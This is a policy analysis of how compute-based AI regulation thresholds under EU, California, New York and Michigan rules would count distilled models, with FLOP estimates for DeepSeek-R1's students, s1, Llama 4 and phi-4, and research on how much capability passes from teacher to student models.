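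Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if dangerous capabilities trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. That matters less if the regulator runs the tests, but Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its powers took effect. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Epoch AI data from May 2026 showing about 18 models above 10^25 FLOP. If each had ten students, the unit would have about 180 more models to consider. It could screen that many with public benchmarks, but probably couldn't test each one thoroughly for, say, the ability to help with biological weapons.

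### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the main published case for regulating developers instead of models. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much this year. They offer the figure as an illustration.

One complaint about compute thresholds is that they miss small models from large companies. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, but o3-mini was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A rule based on company size would cover o3-mini whether or not OpenAI distilled it from a larger model.

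If the invented company spent enough to qualify, its duties would cover both the teacher and the student. It could not avoid those duties by training a new student instead of pruning the teacher, by publishing its synthetic data or by keeping the teacher unreleased. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any model it is training, storing or deploying, so the law wouldn't have to define when one model ends and another begins.

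The company's duties do have to cover all its models, unlike California's release reports, which cover only frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a hybrid where training a single model above 10^26 FLOP triggers duties for all of a company's risky activities. Within one company, this would work like inherited status, but the regulator would never have to add the teacher's compute to the student's.

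According to CSIS, Michigan's H.B. 4668 would cover a model if its compute cost more than $5 million and its developer had spent over $100 million on compute for models in the previous 12 months. The $5 million minimum removes much of the benefit of using company size to cover distilled students. The bill would exempt the hypothetical student, which costs well under $1 million to train, even if its developer were one of the largest in the world.

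A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and so few developers are at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious.

### A small company with a strong teacher

The company rule fails when a small company distils a large company's model. Even at the higher of the API prices given earlier, 4 million reasoning traces cost less than $2.5 million, far below the $1 billion in the sample law.

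A threshold of $1 billion in research spending could also exempt companies that train large models of their own. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $250 million on research compute. Their total research budgets are larger because they include staff pay, but may still be well below $1 billion.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that the Chinese company Moonshot had built its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. If that is right, whether a spending rule covered K3 would depend on Moonshot's budget, which is a poor measure of how much K3 learned from Fable.

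A revenue test has the same gap, and some of its supporters want that gap. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* comes from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. But it fairly points out that several companies now often train the same model in turn, so no single developer bears the whole cost that a per-model threshold is supposed to measure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that company-level regulation may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, though they expect it to remain necessary. They say they have no very good answer for what it would not cover. A second set of rules might work if only a manageable number of smaller firms had such models. Otherwise, they put more weight on making infrastructure resilient to misuse, because strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty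 and might not work.

An abandoned draft of California's SB 53, quoted by CSIS, contained a partial remedy. It would have required the attorney general to alert the legislature if developers with fewer resources, or developers far behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The attorney general could have proposed a response but could not have extended the law to those developers. CSIS doubts that naming distillation in a law, as New York briefly did, would solve the problem, because a technique the law doesn't name could also produce small, powerful models.

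So company-level rules suit students that a large developer makes for itself, and capability tests are better for students made by anyone else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, also advises against relying on compute alone. It finds weaknesses in company-level and evaluation-based thresholds too.

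### If compute only selects models for a closer look

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. Epoch AI doesn't propose abandoning compute, and expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP to keep the number manageable. A compute total that predicts ability poorly can still be good enough to find those models, since a twofold or threefold error matters little when models differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

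Whether a teacher's compute should count depends on what the regulator wants the threshold to do. Erben and colleagues leave open whether a threshold should give early warning of new capabilities or catch every model that has reached a certain level. A regulator that wants early warning can ignore most students, because the teacher is already on its list and a weaker copy reveals little about what is coming next. The same reasoning makes the Commission's exemption for parent models easier to defend, provided the regulator knows about teachers that companies never release.

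Finding every model at a given capability level is much harder without information about teachers, because a strong student can have very little training compute of its own. The regulator could get this information without a combined total by asking each developer to name the teacher and report, as far as it knows them, separate figures for the compute used to train the student, generate the teacher's outputs and train the teacher. The regulator could then test the students of the strongest teachers first. If a closed teacher's compute is secret, its name would often be enough. Separate figures would also let the regulator compare a student's scores with its own compute, which a single total would obscure.

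This works smoothly only if being selected leads just to a test. In the EU, the duties apply immediately, so companies would still have good reason to dispute what counts toward the compute total. The AI Office could probably use its existing power to request information to ask about teacher models anyway, without changing what the guidelines count.

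## What each rule says about distilled models released in 2025

The choice of rule changes the result for the invented company's student model, but it does so for real student models less often than that example suggests. The result can also depend on details that the rules barely address, such as who trained the base model and whether the teacher was processing the student's data anyway.

Many student models start from an existing base model. The EU guidelines count the compute used to produce inherited weights, and California's definition counts the original training run together with later modifications. The student-only and generation-inclusive totals below therefore include the base model's training compute. A developer-wide count leaves out a downloaded base model, because Casper and colleagues exempt open resources that a developer gets for free.

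The results show how each rule would classify a model, not which duties its provider has today. According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All the models below came out before 2 August 2025.

### Six students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released six distilled models along with their teacher, R1, in January 2025. It built R1 on V3-Base, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3-Base's training compute was therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion of V3's parameters instead of the active ones would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the teacher well over the EU's upper threshold.

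R1's reinforcement learning adds about 1% at most, by the revised estimate given earlier. A more cautious upper limit for the total, based on GPU hours, is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that each of the 2,935,000 GPU hours spent on V3 and R1, counting the shared base once, delivered as much computation as an hour of V3's pre-training.

The European Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware. In its example for H100 chips, it assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. DeepSeek's H800 is a version of the H100 with the same peak speed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2,664,000 GPU hours for pre-training, which on those assumptions comes to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, over 40% more than the formula gives. The two methods agree if the chips averaged about 35% of their peak speed. DeepSeek knows its real utilisation, but an outsider has to guess it, so the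 formula, which doesn't use utilisation, is safer here.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the students trained on 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. DeepSeek made two or three passes through the samples, so each student trained on at most 12.9 billion tokens. Alibaba reports 18 trillion training tokens for its Qwen2.5 models, and Meta reports about 15 trillion for the two Llama models. The table assumes three passes and leaves out some extra mathematics training that the two smallest Qwen base models received.

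| Student | Base model, FLOP | Fine-tuning, FLOP | Base and teacher together, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 3.5 to 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.2 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^20 | 4.1 to 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 4.0 to 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 4.9 to 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Qwen 32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 6.8 to 7.1 × 10^24 |
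| Llama 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^21 | 9.6 to 9.9 × 10^24 |

Fine-tuning adds only about 0.07% to the training compute of a Qwen base model and 0.09% to that of a Llama base model. These percentages don't depend on the model's size, because the number of parameters cancels out of the comparison.

Generating the training data also took little compute. Writing the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek kept took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The full figure is higher because DeepSeek sampled several answers to each prompt and discarded the wrong ones, but creating the data took only 5,000 GPU hours. At the peak speed that the Commission assumes, the chips could have performed at most 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, which is about a tenth of the smallest student's total and 0.5% of the 32-billion-parameter student's.

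All six students therefore fall between the 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP thresholds under both the student-only and generation-inclusive counts. The smallest exceeds the lower threshold only because the counts include its base model's training compute. The Commission's guidelines give the same figure of 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP for an unnamed model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, numbers that match Qwen2.5-1.5B.

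The 70-billion-parameter student comes to between 9.6 and 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP when its base and its teacher are both counted, just under the upper threshold. Epoch AI's original estimate for the reinforcement learning, a fifth of pre-training, would raise the total to about 10.2 × 10^24, and the hardware estimate for V3 would raise it to 11 × 10^24, both above the threshold. These differences are well within the EU's 30% error margin, so two people estimating in good faith could disagree about whether the model exceeds the threshold.

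The result is close only if a rule counts the compute of both the open base and the teacher. The EU's rule would count both if the Commission dropped its exemption for parent models. Casper and colleagues' version of the developer-wide count excludes the downloaded base, so every student's total is 3.3 to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Under the one-third rule for modified models, DeepSeek would have had to train a Qwen model on about 6 trillion tokens, over 450 times as many as it used, to become the provider of the modified model. If the teacher's compute counted as part of the modification, however, DeepSeek would become the provider of all six students, because R1's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is more than a third of the compute used to train even the largest base model.

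R1 is below the EU's upper threshold, so its students would inherit no status from it. Five of them started from models that had only been pre-trained, but the largest started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned as an assistant. Meta's paper on the Llama 3 family describes using the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, to improve the smaller ones after pre-training. If Meta did the same for Llama 3.3, then Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is itself a student of a model above the threshold, and an inherited-status rule that covered students of students would regulate DeepSeek's largest student.

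V3-Base may also have unintended teachers. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data to pre-training, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If a rule sets no minimum share of training data that must come from a teacher, R1 and all six of its students could inherit their status from OpenAI's models because of text that DeepSeek says it picked up by accident.

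### A thousand traces from Gemini

Some student models are trained on far less text. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made s1-32B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a closed model available through an API. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP at the Commission's assumed speed and utilisation. Training the base model took almost 300,000 times as much compute.

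The group generated traces for 59,029 questions before choosing the best thousand. Google has not disclosed Gemini's size. If it had 100 billion active parameters and wrote 10,000 tokens per question, generating the traces took about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, ten times the compute used for training. Even with a teacher ten times larger, generation would take far less than 1% of the base model's compute. The Commission might not count the generation compute anyway, because the group published its data, but the guidelines don't specify whether publishing the selected samples also exempts the discarded ones.

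Both the student-only and the generation-inclusive count therefore give s1-32B about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of which Alibaba used to train the base model. A developer-wide count gives about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. It excludes the training of both the base model and Google's model, because the group got the first for free and used the second only as an API customer. Although the developer-wide rule is meant to count the most compute, it gives by far the smallest total here, below even the 10^23 threshold.

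That total also looks too small for a model with strong mathematical ability. Still, it is hard to see why training on a thousand samples should add all of Gemini's training compute to the count. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model had already learned to reason during pre-training, and that their fine-tuning only activated the ability. If they are right, the ability comes mostly from compute that a student-only count already includes.

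The teacher still made a difference. A week after releasing s1, the group replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions and repeated the training on the same base model. The new student, s1.1, did significantly better. Only the traces had changed, so the improvement must have come from them.

If distilled models inherited their teachers' compute, s1.1 would be unregulated because its teacher, R1, is below 10^25 FLOP. The status of s1 would depend on Gemini's training compute, which Google has not disclosed. If that figure is above the threshold, the rule would regulate s1 but not s1.1, even though the two models are nearly identical and s1.1 is the stronger one.

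Allocating the teacher's compute by number of samples wouldn't help much. Training on all 59,000 traces took 394 GPU hours, compared with 7 for the selected thousand, and brought no substantial improvement, while training on a random thousand gave much worse results. This method would assign the larger run 59 times as much of Gemini's compute as the selected thousand for about the same result.

Much of the value came from selecting the questions, and other models helped with that. Two Qwen models attempted each question so the group could remove the easy ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded their answers and sorted the questions by subject. Claude's judgements helped determine what the student learned, but it wrote none of the traces, so it isn't a teacher in the usual sense.

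It would be reasonable to test s1 once because it had a strong teacher. Imposing full duties on it because of Gemini's compute would be much harder to defend, since almost anyone can afford to repeat the fine-tuning and whether the duties applied would depend on the choice of teacher.

### Llama 4 and its unreleased teacher

Meta's Llama 4 release is the closest real case to that of the invented company. In April 2025, Meta released Scout and Maverick, both distilled from Behemoth, a larger model that was still in training and that Meta did not release with them. Meta reports that Scout and Maverick have 17 billion active parameters each, and that it trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion. It reports 288 billion active parameters for Behemoth. Meta gave no separate token count for Behemoth but described a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens,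 so the table assumes 30 trillion.

| Part | Scout, FLOP | Maverick, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Student compute | 4.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Running Behemoth once on every student token | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Training Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^25 |

Both models fall below 10^25 FLOP under a student-only count but come to more than five times that figure under a developer-wide count. Even if the assumption about Behemoth's training data is badly wrong, the developer-wide count would still put both above 10^25 FLOP, because Behemoth passed that figure after fewer than 6 trillion tokens.

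The students of DeepSeek's R1 learned from finished reasoning traces after pre-training, and those traces made up less than 0.1% of their training tokens. Maverick learned from Behemoth's soft labels during pre-training, so the teacher could influence most of what it learned. The case for counting the teacher's compute is therefore stronger for Maverick than for s1.

Under the generation-inclusive count, generation compute seldom takes a student across a threshold, but Llama 4 is a difficult case because it combines a very large teacher with an enormous amount of student data. If Meta had run Behemoth separately on every token, Maverick's total would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and Scout's 2.7 × 10^25. Both would exceed the EU's upper threshold under the current guidelines, even with none of Behemoth's training compute counted.

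Meta avoided much of that work. Epoch AI notes that Maverick was technically "codistilled", here meaning that it learned from Behemoth while Behemoth was still being trained. Training a model already requires a forward pass over each token, which produces the probabilities needed to train a student. Meta could therefore use the same pass to train both models, and said it ran Behemoth separately only for data that was new to the student.

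The Commission's guidelines don't settle how to count a shared pass. The pass contributes to the student's capabilities, which favors including it under the general rule. But it is also part of training a parent model, which the guidelines exempt. The exemption seems the more natural reading because Meta would have run the pass without any student, though a regulator could argue the opposite. It would be strange if two companies made the same student from the same soft labels and only the less efficient one exceeded the threshold.

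On the narrower reading, Maverick passes 10^25 FLOP only if Meta ran Behemoth separately on more than about 13 trillion of Maverick's 22 trillion training tokens. Scout passes only if Meta did this for more than about 10 trillion of Scout's 40 trillion tokens. Meta described Scout's distillation in less detail, so Scout's total could be almost anywhere between 4.1 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

Behemoth also falls between the two cases that Erben and colleagues considered, frozen teachers and models that learn from each other. It was still changing during distillation but, as far as Meta has explained, did not learn from its students.

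Under inherited status, Scout and Maverick would be regulated as soon as their teacher, Behemoth, was. A rule based on Behemoth's compute would also cover them, since Behemoth must have passed the EU threshold long before its training ended. A rule that applied only to students of released models would cover neither. New York's repealed clause would not cover them either, because it required a teacher trained with about twice Behemoth's 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

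### Phi-4 and the compute behind its data

A teacher model generated much of the pre-training data for Microsoft's phi-4. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Microsoft made its weights public in January 2025. Pre-training took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula. Training on another 250 billion tokens to extend the model to longer inputs and fine-tuning on 8 billion tokens bring the total to about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

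Microsoft reports in phi-4's model card that it trained the model on 1,920 H100 chips for 21 days. Under the Commission's usual assumptions, that comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the formula's result. The two estimates would match if the chips averaged about a quarter of their peak speed. Even at full speed, the chips could not have exceeded 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Both methods therefore put phi-4's own training above 10^23 FLOP and well below 10^25.

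Synthetic text made up 40% of the pre-training tokens, and model-written versions of web pages another 15%. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the main teacher. Epoch AI's figure of about 25% of pre-training compute puts the compute for generating this data at 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a far larger share than for R1's students or s1. Because Microsoft has kept the data private, a count that covers data generation has to include this compute, which brings the total to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

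The 25% is uncertain. Abdin and colleagues report about 400 billion tokens in their synthetic datasets, but their breakdown of the training data lists 580 billion synthetic and rewritten tokens. Generating 400 billion tokens once would take 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP if the teacher had around 260 billion active parameters, but OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4o's size. Microsoft also had models criticise and revise their drafts, and sampled several answers to the same question to check whether they agreed, so the teacher must have processed more text than ended up in the data.

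Counting the compute used to generate phi-4's synthetic training data does not change which thresholds the model passes. By Epoch AI's estimate, generation adds a quarter to the model's training compute, which is less than the 30% error that the Commission tolerates. Generation would have to take more than 40 times the estimated compute to bring the model over 10^25 FLOP. Generation compute was low partly because the teacher wrote the synthetic text only once, while Microsoft used it almost 14 times in training.

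Under Casper and colleagues' rule, phi-4's total would include GPT-4o's own training if Microsoft and OpenAI count as formal partners. They could reasonably qualify, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied much of its computing power. Phi-4 would then pass 10^25 FLOP if GPT-4o had taken more than about 9 × 10^24 to train. That seems likely for a leading model of 2024, given that Meta used about four times that much for its largest Llama model that year. If the companies don't count as partners, phi-4 stays at 1.1 × 10^24.

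The result under a developer-wide rule depends on the legal relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI, while inherited status depends only on GPT-4o's compute. Microsoft could object to both, because phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o on some science and mathematics tests, which Abdin and colleagues take as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation.

### Which results depend on the rule

Each cell below gives the highest threshold a model passes, with the total FLOP in brackets. The last column shows whether the model would inherit regulated status from its direct teacher at the EU's 10^25 threshold.

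| Student | Student-only | Generation-inclusive | Developer-wide | Inherited status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 10^23 (3.5 × 10^24) | 10^23 (3.5 × 10^24) | 10^23 (3.3 to 3.6 × 10^24) | No |
| R1 student, Llama 70B | 10^23 (6.3 × 10^24) | 10^23 (6.3 × 10^24) | 10^23 (3.3 to 3.6 × 10^24) | No |
| s1-32B | 10^23 (3.5 × 10^24) | 10^23 (3.5 × 10^24) | None (about 10^20) | Depends on Gemini |
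| Llama 4 Scout | 10^23 (4.1 × 10^24) | 10^23 or 10^25 (4.1 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25) | 10^25 (at least 5.6 × 10^25) | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10^23 (2.2 × 10^24) | 10^23 or 10^25 (2.2 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25) | 10^25 (at least 5.4 × 10^25) | Yes |
| Phi-4 | 10^23 (8.6 × 10^23) | 10^23 (1.1 × 10^24) | 10^23, or probably 10^25 if OpenAI counts as a partner | Probably |

Whether the two Llama 4 models exceed the EU's upper threshold clearly depends on the choice of rule, and the same is probably true of phi-4. The choice makes no difference to the R1 students unless a rule counts the training compute of both the base model and the teacher, and even then only the largest student comes close to the threshold. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the choice affects s1.

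The most affected models came from companies that had a very large teacher of their own or a close partner with one. This supports the argument for a developer-wide count, since those companies can find out the teacher's compute. It also weakens the complaint that counting teachers would cover small developers, at least if the rule excludes teachers that a developer only uses through an API. The drawback of that exclusion is that almost no compute would be counted for a model like s1.

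No total in the table reaches 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York. Scout comes closest at 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes its own training, Behemoth's training and a separate forward pass for every token. Behemoth, the largest teacher with published figures, would have needed about 58 trillion training tokens to pass 10^26 FLOP.

Newer teachers may well be above that threshold. The White House says Moonshot distilled K3, a 2026 model, from Anthropic's Fable, but the same calculation isn't possible for this pair because Anthropic doesn't publish parameter or token counts for its models. If training Fable took more than 10^26 FLOP, an inherited-status rule at that threshold would cover K3, while California's current definition would count only the compute used to train K3 itself.

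## How much ability passes from teacher to student

Adding Behemoth's training compute to Maverick's raises Maverick's total about 25-fold. That total makes sense as a measure of ability only if Maverick learned a great deal from Behemoth that it would not have learned from ordinary text. The direct way to find out would be to train a second Maverick without a teacher, which would take another 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Several groups have run similar comparisons on smaller models.

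### Soft labels and the quality of the teacher

The most systematic comparison is in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's soft labels. The researchers measured each model's loss, which is its average cross-entropy on real text (lower is better).

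To separate the effect of a teacher's quality from that of its training compute, researchers in one study held the student's size and data fixed and varied the teacher. They trained teachers at several compute budgets, dividing each budget between parameters and tokens in different ways. Teachers with the same loss produced students with the same loss, regardless of the teachers' size or training data.

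The fitted relation is

L(student) = L(teacher) + M × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ,

where N is the student's number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it learns from, and the other letters in the bracket are fitted constants. M describes how hard the teacher is to imitate:

M = L(teacher)^(−c₀) × [1 + (L(teacher) / (d × L(alone)))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f).

L(alone) is the loss the same student would reach on the same number of tokens without a teacher, and c₀, c₁, d and f are also fitted constants. The formula predicts the measured losses to within about 1%.

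As the teacher improves, L(teacher) falls but M rises, because a better teacher's predictions are harder for the student to match. At first L(teacher) falls faster than M rises, so the student improves too. Past some point M rises faster, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well the two models learn and not just on their sizes, so a small teacher trained for a very long time can also be too good for its student.

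This complicates any rule that counts teacher compute. A badly proportioned teacher needs more compute than a well-proportioned one to reach the same loss, so a developer-wide count would give their students different totals even though the students are equally good. Better algorithms would presumably have the same effect, although the study didn't vary them. Once the capacity gap sets in, training the teacher with more compute raises the student's total but makes the student worse.

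Teacher compute is still somewhat informative, since models built the same way usually reach a lower loss with more compute. But the teacher's loss or test scores are better evidence and often easier to obtain.

The study also compared distillation with ordinary training. If the teacher's training compute is not counted, distillation produces a better model up to a certain amount of student compute, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training produces a better model, because the student can learn as much as its size allows from the text itself. If the teacher's training compute comes out of the same budget, ordinary training always produces a better model of the student's size.

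The last result means that, in these experiments, the developer-wide total is an upper limit on the compute a model of the same size would have needed to match the student without a teacher. Adding all of the teacher's compute therefore always overstates that amount. Counting only the student's compute understates it in the range where distillation helps.

These results measure loss on ordinary text at modest scale. The invented student trains on about ten times as many tokens as any model in the study, and Maverick on over forty times as many. Small differences in loss are also a poor guide to whether a model can solve hard mathematics problems, the ability most developers now want from a reasoning teacher.

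### The same model with and without R1

DeepSeek ran a more direct test with reasoning traces. It trained two copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. One learned from R1's 800,000 samples. The other had no teacher and learned by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the results, in per cent:

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 |
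|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy closed 78% of the gap between the self-taught copy and R1 on AIME, and 43% on GPQA. The fine-tuning added less than 0.1% to the base model's training compute.

How much of this gain to credit to R1 depends on how good DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was. A 32-billion-parameter model can clearly score higher than DeepSeek's 47% with this method. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 83.8% after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The comparison isn't clean, because Qwen3-32B had a newer base model and was first trained on a small set of solutions written by another Alibaba model. But if DeepSeek's reinforcement learning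 had brought its model to 65%, R1's apparent contribution on AIME would have shrunk from 26 points to 8.

A teacher may matter more for smaller students. DeepSeek says its early attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model did not meaningfully improve its AIME score, because the model tended to repeat itself as its answers got longer. A later attempt, with a model of the same size specialised in mathematics, reached 22%. R1's student of that size scored 55.5%.

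Alibaba made a similar comparison for cost. It started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teachers' text, and continued training it in two ways:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 55.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

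Distillation did better with a tenth of the GPU-hours, not counting those Alibaba had used to train the teacher. Both versions had already learned from text written by teacher models, so the comparison leaves out some of what the teachers contributed.

Alibaba also argues that distillation expanded the range of problems the model could solve. It let each version try every AIME problem 64 times and measured the share solved at least once. Reinforcement learning left that share at 90.0% for 2024 and 83.3% for 2025, while distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. However, each year's competition has only 30 problems, so each increase amounts to one extra problem.

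### What the base model already had

Muennighoff and colleagues argue that fine-tuning only activated an ability s1's base model already had. The scores they published for different selections of Gemini's traces lend some support to this view.

The base model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024. Training it on the thousand carefully chosen traces raised the score to 50.0%, and training it on all 59,000 raised it to 53.3%, which is one more problem out of 30. A random thousand raised the score to 36.7%, while a thousand chosen only to cover many subjects left it at 26.7%. The teacher, and therefore the teacher's training compute, was the same each time, yet the student's improvement varied from 23 points with the carefully chosen thousand to none with the thousand chosen only for subject coverage.

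Many of the thousand chosen traces were also wrong, with an automatic grader judging that only 53.6% reached the correct answer. A student that gains 23 points from training on them is probably learning to work through problems at length more than it is learning new mathematics. Accuracy may still matter, since the grader passed 63.0% of the R1 traces used to train the stronger s1.1.

Even so, a thousand traces did not bring out all of the student's ability. R1's student of the same size, trained on 800 times as many samples, scored 72.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand samples could ever match that score.

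DeepSeek's other students give a second view of the base model's share, because all six learned from the same data:

| Student of R1 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 |

The smallest scored less than half as much as the best on AIME, even though its base model had received extra training in mathematics.

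*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on frontier models' reasoning traces with a control, the same model trained only on questions and final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 0.8% before this training, 3.4% after training on answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on traces from small or mid-priced models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. On the harder MATH benchmark, it scored 1% before training, 11% after training on answers, and only 12% to 16% after training on traces.

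The untrained model's scores near zero probably mean that it mostly failed to produce a usable answer, since Alibaba measured 55% on GSM8K for an older and larger Llama base model. If so, much of the jump on GSM8K again came from an ability the model already had. On MATH, where the model had less existing ability, an excellent teacher made little difference to such a small student.

Good results therefore seem to need both a capable base model and a capable teacher, so any split of the credit between them is partly arbitrary.

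### Outside the taught tasks

In 2023, the common view was that copying a stronger model didn't achieve much. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) concluded that open models trained on the outputs of systems like ChatGPT picked up those systems' style and followed instructions better, but fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters often missed the difference because the imitations' answers sounded right.

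Results from R1's students overturn that conclusion for coding and mathematics, probably because the base models are better and the training data contain the teacher's full reasoning. The older finding is still relevant because people can still overestimate a student, though a high mathematics score may now be what misleads them.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* tested R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student on a much wider range of tasks than DeepSeek did. It also tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary assistant that Alibaba made from the same base model:

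| Test | Ordinary assistant | R1's student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 18.8 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2024, translated into 55 languages | 15.3 | 44.6 | 73.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.8 | 49.6 | 70.0 |
| LiveBench (mixed general tasks) | 50.0 | 45.6 | 71.6 |
| Creative writing | 54.6 | 55.0 | 85.5 |
| Multi-IF (instructions in eight languages) | 63.2 | 31.3 | 67.7 |

On AIME 2024, the student scores close behind its teacher, R1. When the same problems are translated, R1's score drops 6 points and the student's drops 28. On the 2025 competition, held after DeepSeek had finished both models, R1 scores 10 points lower than on AIME 2024 and the student 23 points lower. The older problems may have been in the base model's training data, or the student's skill may be more fragile. Either way, the student is less like R1 than its AIME 2024 score suggests.

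The student even does worse than the ordinary assistant on LiveBench and Multi-IF. This doesn't show that training on R1's outputs destroyed an ability, because DeepSeek started from the pre-trained model, which had never had Alibaba's training in following instructions. About three-quarters of DeepSeek's training samples were also reasoning problems. Alibaba's own Qwen3-14B, a distilled model less than half the student's size, scored 74.8 on Multi-IF. It had a newer base model, and its teachers supplied ordinary answers as well as reasoning. Which abilities pass to a student depends heavily on what its developer asks the teacher to demonstrate.

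Other tests also show uneven transfer. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested distilled reasoning models on simple problems, each in several versions with the same solution structure. The models did much better on average than ordinary ones, but their scores still varied widely between versions. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), on-policy distillation on mathematics alone modestly raised a student's score on HiPhO, a physics benchmark, from 38.6 to 41.1.

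That student also beat its teacher at physics. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for students that learned basic forms of reasoning, such as deduction, from abstract exercises. In one comparison, 13 of 16 students outscored their teacher on realistic tasks. So a teacher's results don't set an upper limit on its student's, and a regulator that cleared every student of a harmless teacher would sometimes be wrong.

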